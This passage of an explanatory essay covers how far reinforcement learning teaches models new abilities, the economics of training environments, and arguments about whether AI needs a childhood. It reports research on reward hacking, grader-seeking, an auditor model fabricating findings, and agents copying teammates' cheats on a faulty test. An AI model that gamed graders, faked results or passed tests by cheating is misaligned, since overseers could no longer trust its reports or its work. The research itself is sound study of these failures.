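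They found the reverse. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its expected score is 2% with one attempt per problem and 99.4% with 256 attempts, since 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994. If training then makes the model solve six of the problems every time and the other four never, it will score 60% with either one attempt or 256.

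Lucky guesses could have raised the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess will rarely pass all the tests.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training can narrow a model's range. Roughly, methods that earn above-average reward become more common, and the others become rarer. Suppose two methods start out equally common and work 60% and 50% of the time, and each round of training multiplies a method's share by its success rate. After 25 rounds, the better method accounts for 99% of attempts, so the model will rarely solve a problem that only the other method can solve.

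In one reply to Yue and colleagues, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct too. By that standard, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' manual checks, but those covered only a few dozen problems, and the judging model can make mistakes.

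Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer, more than 2,000 updates, on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that its starting model had failed to solve in every attempt. But on some mathematics tests, its score over many attempts stayed the same or fell. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that practice can teach a model to solve problems that its starting model could not, if the problems come in a suitable order.

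*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some support to the other side. In a controlled setting, a model's prediction error after pretraining strongly predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning. This fits the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but the same result would appear if better-pretrained models learned more from reinforcement learning.

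A learner can work out far more for itself than its teacher passes on, so the small amount of information in rewards doesn't settle how much teaching adds. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per update, or about 5.3 million in all. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so its teachers passed on less than a megabyte, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. Turing described this limit for a pupil who gets only rewards and punishments. But AlphaGo Zero got only one result per game and still became superhuman at Go.

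AlphaGo Zero also shows why "already present" is ambiguous. Its untrained network gave some tiny probability to every legal game, including brilliant ones, but nobody would say it could already play Go. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, but reply that their base models needed only a realistic number of attempts. That is a fair defence of their result for the models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters and fairly little practice. It can't be extended to the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026, because nobody outside the companies has compared those with their base models. If a base model would find a proof only once in a billion attempts, a trained model that can find it has, for practical purposes, a new ability.

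### A market for exercises

Practice needs problems, a place to work on them (which developers call an environment) and a way to mark the results. The environment might be a copy of a travel website where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat, or a spreadsheet program where it has to summarise revenue by region. The grader is usually a program that checks the result, or another model that marks it against a list of criteria.

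In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people who build or use environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one person mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, which would pay for at least a million tasks at $1,000 each.

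According to the people interviewed, managing the experts who write the tasks, checking their work and making sure they aren't getting a language model to do it is harder than finding them. Tasks also go out of date as the model improves. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once about 70% of attempts succeed.

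Post-training has grown quickly. DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's post-training at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model, though neither figure includes earlier experiments. In mid-2025, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with pretraining. By the following January, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributed major gains in capability to companies' growing use of compute for reinforcement learning.

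Even so, exercises cost much less than computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. One company that builds environments estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, which is more than most tasks cost to make. Spending on computing also covers more than teaching. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training of the models it released, and those experiments would have covered designs as well as training methods.

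### Pleasing the grader

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program may look up the later version that contains the fix. Builders often have to revise a grader many times before it stops rewarding such tricks.

DeepSeek designed its training around this problem. It graded reasoning tasks only by fixed rules, because it had found that models learn to exploit neural networks used as graders. It left mathematical proofs out of R1's practice because they were too hard to mark reliably. For general requests it needed a network as a grader, but used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training with it led to reward hacking.

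In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) had to revise their grader while training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded the investigator for alarming findings, it learned to make them up. They then planted behaviours in the models under investigation and rewarded it for identifying them, but it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because without them the investigator made too many false accusations.

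Reward hacking is not inevitable. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes deliberately placed in four test environments, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing the behaviour through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The model family may matter, since some families transferred reward hacking from one coding problem to another much more readily than others.

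A more general worry is that a model may learn to care about the grader itself. A pupil who studies what the examiner likes can get the same marks as one who studies chemistry, so you can't tell them apart by marks alone. To separate the two in models, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks about programming style. One copy read that graders reward one way of writing a list in code while the developer prefers another, and the second copy read the opposite. If 70% of the first copy's programs use the first style and 20% of the second copy's do, the "grader gap" is the difference, 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

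The grader's preferences must conflict with the developer's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model told only what the grader likes might adopt that style because it assumes the user likes it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. The gaps stayed fairly small when the test set users, developers and an invented law against each other, with no grader involved. The late version's honesty was also much more likely than the early version's to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

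This is good evidence that the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This may be because Olmo's training was shorter or less varied, or because its graders were harder to exploit.

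Variety in training environments is a plausible cause. Suppose a model gets 1,000 useful updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can get as much reinforcement as the habit of working out what the grader rewards. If they come from 100 environments, each local trick gets about ten updates, while the general habit can get all 1,000. *Physics of RL* studies a toy model in which, given enough variety, reward-seeking can outcompete local tricks even if it is very rare at the start. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively.

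Careful checking and sensible planning also work across environments, and training reinforces them for the same reason. A developer who wants general ability has good reason to vary the exercises, but this may also teach the model to look for the marking scheme. The developer can't tell from better marks which of the two the model has learned.

### Who gets the credit?

R1-Zero supports part of the education claim. With the architecture held fixed, practice made a model five times as likely to solve a competition problem. Once practice begins, the choice of learning algorithm seems to matter fairly little. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms by how far the trained model's score in one attempt fell short of the base model's score in 256 attempts. The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for every algorithm whose results they highlight. DeepSeek found that an older algorithm nearly matched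 GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning, but did much worse with its usual settings.

But the same kind of practice helps some learners less than others. DeepSeek reported that extensive reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter model to only 47% on AIME 2024, whereas a model of that size trained on R1's worked solutions reached 72.6%. Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on R1's solutions solved problems that its base model couldn't, even with many attempts. So the small models could use good methods they had trouble finding by themselves, much as Burke and Wills could have eaten nardoo safely if someone had taught them how to prepare it. The teacher, R1, was a larger model that had itself learned by practice.

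The method of practice, GRPO, is also an invention. By the definitions used here, it belongs to the design because it is a learning algorithm, while the problems and the marks belong to training. The grader is harder to classify. In Cannell's universal learning machine, the reward system is one of the few things built in, and a child's pleasure, pain and curiosity come largely from its genes. A language model has no built-in reward system during practice, so people have to build one for each task. Someone comparing how hard it is to teach a child and a machine will therefore count the work of creating a reward system as design for the child and as teaching for the machine.

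## Would a machine have to grow up among people?

A language model's training includes reading, worked examples and practice, but little that resembles a childhood. The model has no body or family, and nothing happens to it between lessons. Several critics of AI think that a machine can't become intelligent without such things. If they are right, the claim that teaching a learner is harder than designing one holds in an especially strong form, because people would have to raise the machine and couldn't hurry the process.

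### Dreyfus and the missing childhood

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) revives the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's conclusion that computers can't acquire intelligence at all because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964, and he wrote it a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of Rand's AI project thought the report was nonsense and opposed publication, but it became Rand's most requested report, and Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

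Dreyfus's argument starts from tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. A cyclist who begins to fall to the left steers left, along a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't improve their riding. Dreyfus thought that people pick up such knowledge by having bodies and growing up among others who already have it. They know what a chair is because they have always lived in a culture where people sit on chairs. A programmer can write down only what somebody can state, so tacit knowledge never gets into the machine.

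This was a good objection to expert systems, which were programs made of rules stated by specialists, because experts who try to state their rules tend to fall back on the ones they followed as beginners. But it is a poor one against neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo learned the kind of judgement Go players can only describe as "good shape", but he regards Go as an idealised world, very different from the one people live in.

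He argues that intelligence in the human world requires knowledge of causes, which a learner can get only by intervening. Around 1850 the London doctor John Snow noticed that cholera had killed 315 people per 10,000 households among one water company's customers and only 37 among another's. He then had a suspect pump shut off. A program that only finds patterns in records could have found the difference in deaths, but it could not have had the pump shut off.

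That was a fair description of most programs in 2020. Fjelland talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual Turing-test contest five times, and it called one of his questions dumb but couldn't explain why. Current models handle such conversations easily, and they can also intervene. To learn a game in ARC-AGI-3, a model tries a control and checks what changes. These games are much simpler than Victorian London, but they show that a program can act and learn from the result without a childhood.

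Fjelland also borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist's patients have nightmares and believe that people are watching them and will hurt them. He works hard to help them, but they all get worse. Then Roszak reveals that the office is in Buchenwald. Fjelland says we understand the patients because we too are in the world, and that facts about brain chemistry wouldn't help. But most readers have never been near a concentration camp, and they understand the patients after reading that one sentence. Understanding the patients requires knowledge of their situation, and text can convey much of that knowledge.

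Turing had considered a machine with no hands or feet. Proudfoot notes that Turing cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, as proof that education needs only two-way communication. Keller had a body and a family, so she isn't a perfect example. Language turned out to be what machines without bodies learned best, although Turing had thought they would do well at chess and code-breaking but struggle to learn languages, which seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

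### Decades of babysitting

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used childhood to make an argument about speed. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, replies to people who expect a machine to go from human level to far beyond it in a very short time. The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligent creatures start out helpless and need years of contact with the world and with other people.
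2. Events in the real world take seconds or longer, however fast the observer can think.
3. The first AI will have only humans to interact with, so it will develop at a human pace.
4. Among animals, more intelligent species have longer childhoods.

Cegłowski concludes that people would have to look after an AI for decades before it was competent enough to be dangerous. He allows that the process might go faster for a machine, but says it isn't clear how much faster.

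The third premise doesn't account for writing. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 84,000 years to read that much. The people who wrote the text did learn at a human pace. Somebody had to keep bees for years before writing a good manual, but someone else can read it in an afternoon. So the second premise applies to whoever first has an experience, and much less to those who learn from the written record. In this sense Dreyfus was right that a machine needs a culture, but it could learn from that culture's writing without growing up in it.

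### 538 years in a day

Simulation is another way around the second premise, because a simulated event can take only as long as the computer needs to calculate it. This is how AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days. Driving is a harder case because it involves other people and a messy world. Developers often let a driving program practise among copies of itself because, as *TerraZero* (2026) explains, the traffic then improves with the program, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent did.

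*DriveZero* (2026) describes a driving program that practised in 196,608 simulated worlds at once. If each world ran at the speed of real life, the program would get about 538 years of experience in one day. If the simulator ran ten times faster than real life, it would get about 5,380 years. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 12 years of waking experience by the age of eighteen. All the worlds train a single set of weights, so a crash in one can change how the program drives in all the others.

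However, 538 years in a day differs from a life of 538 years because every copy drives with the same weights between updates, so none can build on what the others have just found. The main version of the program in *DriveZero* had 2,400 updates, which limits how many times one lesson could build on another. Adding more worlds doesn't raise that limit.

A little human data can partly make up for limited simulation, but in one study more simulation helped more. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that with 100 simulated maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving raised a program's score from 0.60 to 0.72. With no human data, a program with 1,000 maps scored 0.87, and one with 50,000 maps scored 0.91. Three hours of human driving helped less than 30 minutes did.

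A program trained only with copies of itself may still drive badly among people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such programs drift away from human habits and may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an example from a project that hopes to use its programs on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In constructed tests, the programs got through intersections without collisions, but they also exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Copies of the same program may well cooperate in ways that a tired driver won't. A machine therefore needs people, or at least recordings of them, to learn local customs.

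Cegłowski's first and fourth premises matter less once one machine has been trained. V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy them in about nine minutes. Every human child has to start again, but a developer can train a machine once and then copy it. Cegłowski doubted, though, that a machine could redesign itself and move into the new design without learning everything again. A developer with a new architecture usually does have to repeat the pretraining, but that takes months rather than decades, and the old model can generate training data for the new one, as R1 did for smaller models.

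### What can't be hurried

Cegłowski's argument still holds where a learner has to wait for events to happen and nobody has a good record or simulation of them. Extra copies let a developer try more things at once, but they don't produce any of the results sooner. A thousand copies can plant a thousand vineyards on the same morning, and they will all wait about three years for the first proper harvest. The same goes for finding out whether a drug does harm after ten years of use, or whether a new way of running a hospital makes good nurses leave.

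Skill with the hands is a less extreme case. A robot learns in seconds whether it has dropped a cup, but each physical attempt takes time and wears out parts, and simulators are poor at friction and touch. Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, discuss how little good data there is from robots handling real objects. NYU's *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the announcement of a talk by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, puts the training data of large vision-language models at around 100,000 years' worth. If robots needed as much experience as those models, 10,000 of them working nonstop would take ten years to collect it. They might need less, since Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, argues that old-fashioned engineering can close the gap, which would mean building in some of what a robot would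 otherwise have to learn.

### Robots with teachers

Some researchers took the idea of a machine childhood literally, beginning soon after Turing proposed his child machine. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program for a Cambridge computer that simulated a small child on a shopping trip. According to Proudfoot, the program learned which shop stocked which items, so it could go straight to the right one next time.

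In the 1990s Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Cog, a robot with a head, torso, arms, hands, cameras and microphones. Many people helped train it to reach for things and play with toys. Another MIT robot, Kismet, had a cartoonish face and babbled like a baby. People spoke to it in baby talk and apologised for disturbing it. Kismet never learned to talk, though it got much of the attention that teaches babies to do so.

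Later robots copied babies more closely. Diego-san, a robot toddler in California, learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth. Its builders found that four-month-old babies time their smiles so that their mothers smile as much as possible while they smile as little as possible themselves. The researchers programmed this pattern into the robot, so it didn't learn it from a mother. Proudfoot concluded in 2017 that developmental robotics was still far from building a machine with an infant's social intelligence.

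The Israeli company Ai tried to raise a child machine without a body. Around 2000, its program HAL learned to chat by typing with a trainer, Anat Treister-Goren, who acted as a parent and rewarded good replies. Language experts who read the conversations took HAL for a toddler. The company planned to train it to converse like an adult, but never showed a version that came close.

The iCub, a child-sized robot that a European project designed and the Italian Institute of Technology now develops, has been more useful, mainly to psychologists. Anthony Morse, Linda Smith and colleagues (2015) used it to study how babies connect a new word with an object that is out of sight. Their robot used its posture to link the two, and the researchers found that babies also lost the connection when they changed posture, for instance from sitting to standing. So a body can affect how a child learns a word,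 but language models learn words without one.

The most explicit plan came from GoodAI, a company in Prague. In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) proposed a "School for AI", in which a machine would learn simple general skills first and then use them to learn harder ones. They compared this to teaching a child to get to the airport. A newborn has almost no chance of learning that directly, but a child who can already walk and open doors might. They thought designing the learner and designing its lessons were equally important, and that the best choice of each depended on the other.

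In 2017 GoodAI offered prizes for a program that could learn in this gradual way. The programs exchanged characters with a simulated teacher and got feedback on their answers. The company received eight programs and tested them on a secret series of tasks. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the best program solved nearly a quarter of the series, and that some spent all 24 hours of computing time on the first task. GoodAI did not award the main prize, but split $7,000 among the four entrants with the most promising ideas.

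Cog and HAL had far less experience than a child, so they may have failed because of their design or because of their upbringing. GoodAI's contest is more informative because every entrant faced the same lessons. GoodAI had a curriculum but no learner that could follow it, a problem much like that of the baby machines that Minsky said had stalled. By 2020, GoodAI was paying outside researchers to work on open questions about a new architecture called Badger (Czech Technical University, 2020).

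### Libraries or pupils?

Language models may have got further than these robots without any upbringing because they aren't learners in the sense that a child is. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, so nobody has to know all of it. A model similarly summarises what people have written, and can rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the people the developer paid to rate the model's answers.

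On this view, language models pass on what people invent, and *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* calls them "imitation engines". Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative* describes a test in which someone has to draw a circle without the usual tool and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The right choice is the teapot, because its round base can be traced. In the test, 85% of children and 95% of adults chose the teapot, while five language models of the time chose it in between 8% and 76% of their answers.

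Farrell and colleagues are right about where the models' knowledge comes from, and this explains how a machine can acquire a culture without growing up among people. They are less convincing when they say that more data and computing power won't turn such models into agents. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restated the view in May 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* calls it a "category error" to treat such models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. Yet the models of late 2026 complete freelance projects and have proved new theorems. The claim may still be true of motives, since a model works on whatever it receives, but an agent can be capable without choosing its own goals.

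Pure imitation has a serious weakness. A driving program that only copies recordings of good drivers rarely sees the moments just before an accident, because good drivers seldom get into them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares this with a method in which a pupil program drives and a teacher program, itself trained by self-play, shows what it would have done in each situation the pupil reaches. Beyond 10 million steps of experience, the pupils with a teacher did better than the imitators. Near a braking car, the pupil with a teacher slowed down and steered round it, while the imitator failed to do so. A parent who corrects a child's own mistakes has the same advantage over one who only sets a good example.

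### Bad company

Children also learn from other children, and AI agents increasingly work in teams that share their results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether such agents pick up bad habits from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Under the instructions, an agent could not use any trick to get round the tests, and had to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required.

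Most of the experiments used one of OpenAI's models, gpt-5.6-luna. These are its results from several of them:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **No teammates** | 7% |
| **Only honest work by teammates** | 4% |
| **A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted** | 94% |
| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it** | 34% |

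The agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission, or they may have lacked a way to pass the test until a teammate showed them one. Vaid finds evidence for both. Changing only the label on a cheat greatly changed how many agents copied it, but many copied it even when the label said "rejected". When Vaid told single agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 44% cheated without seeing an example.

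Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning in the team's chat if the system hadn't yet judged the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

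This resembles peer pressure more than upbringing, because the agents' weights never changed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. For the effect to last, the cheats would have to get into a permanent memory or a later model's training data, which Vaid didn't test.

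The same social setting affected different models very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the variation. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the results don't establish a fixed ranking of AI developers.

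### Raising a good machine

Cannell argues that if a practical general AI will be organised much like a brain, it will start out much like a baby, and the methods people use to raise decent children should work on it too. He thinks infants are born with some simple reward circuitry that helps them learn complex human values from adults, rather than with the values themselves. He would also have developers test each design by raising machines in a simulated world with, say, only medieval knowledge, so that even a malicious one could do little harm. They would then copy only the designs whose machines turned out kind.

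Critics object that good parents sometimes raise a child who has no conscience. Twin and adoption studies partly support them. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) compared identical and non-identical twins at the age of seven and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that adopted toddlers tended to be more callous if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour. But the link was much weaker when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of praise and encouragement. So a good upbringing makes a difference, but some children are more prone to callousness to begin with.

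Cruel and kind people have nearly the same genes and the same kind of brain, whereas a machine could differ from both much more than they differ from each other. Nim, the chimpanzee who learned to sign, had plenty of affection from people, but he also bit his teachers. The bites became more dangerous as he grew, and nobody blamed them on his teachers having taught him the wrong values.

Cannell replies that sociopaths exist and civilisation survives them. That is reassuring about people, because sociopaths are a small minority and not much more powerful than anyone else, but a developer who runs a million copies of one set of weights gets the same flaw a million times. He also says that engineers could copy whatever evolution did to produce a conscience, which can't be harder than copying the whole brain. But nobody has copied the whole brain, and the progress of language models suggests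 that companies may build a general AI without doing so, in which case the conscience wouldn't come with it.

The simulated medieval world has a different problem, because a machine could pass the test by learning what the examiners like. Even if it passed honestly, the developers would learn only how it behaves in the company it met there. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so most of them would have passed if tested separately.

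The behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can make a model that resists bad company. It also complicates the comparison with children. Evolution has already given most children the capacity for sympathy and shame that moral teaching relies on. A language model starts with random weights, so its developers have to use training to produce both good behaviour and the dispositions that would make it last.
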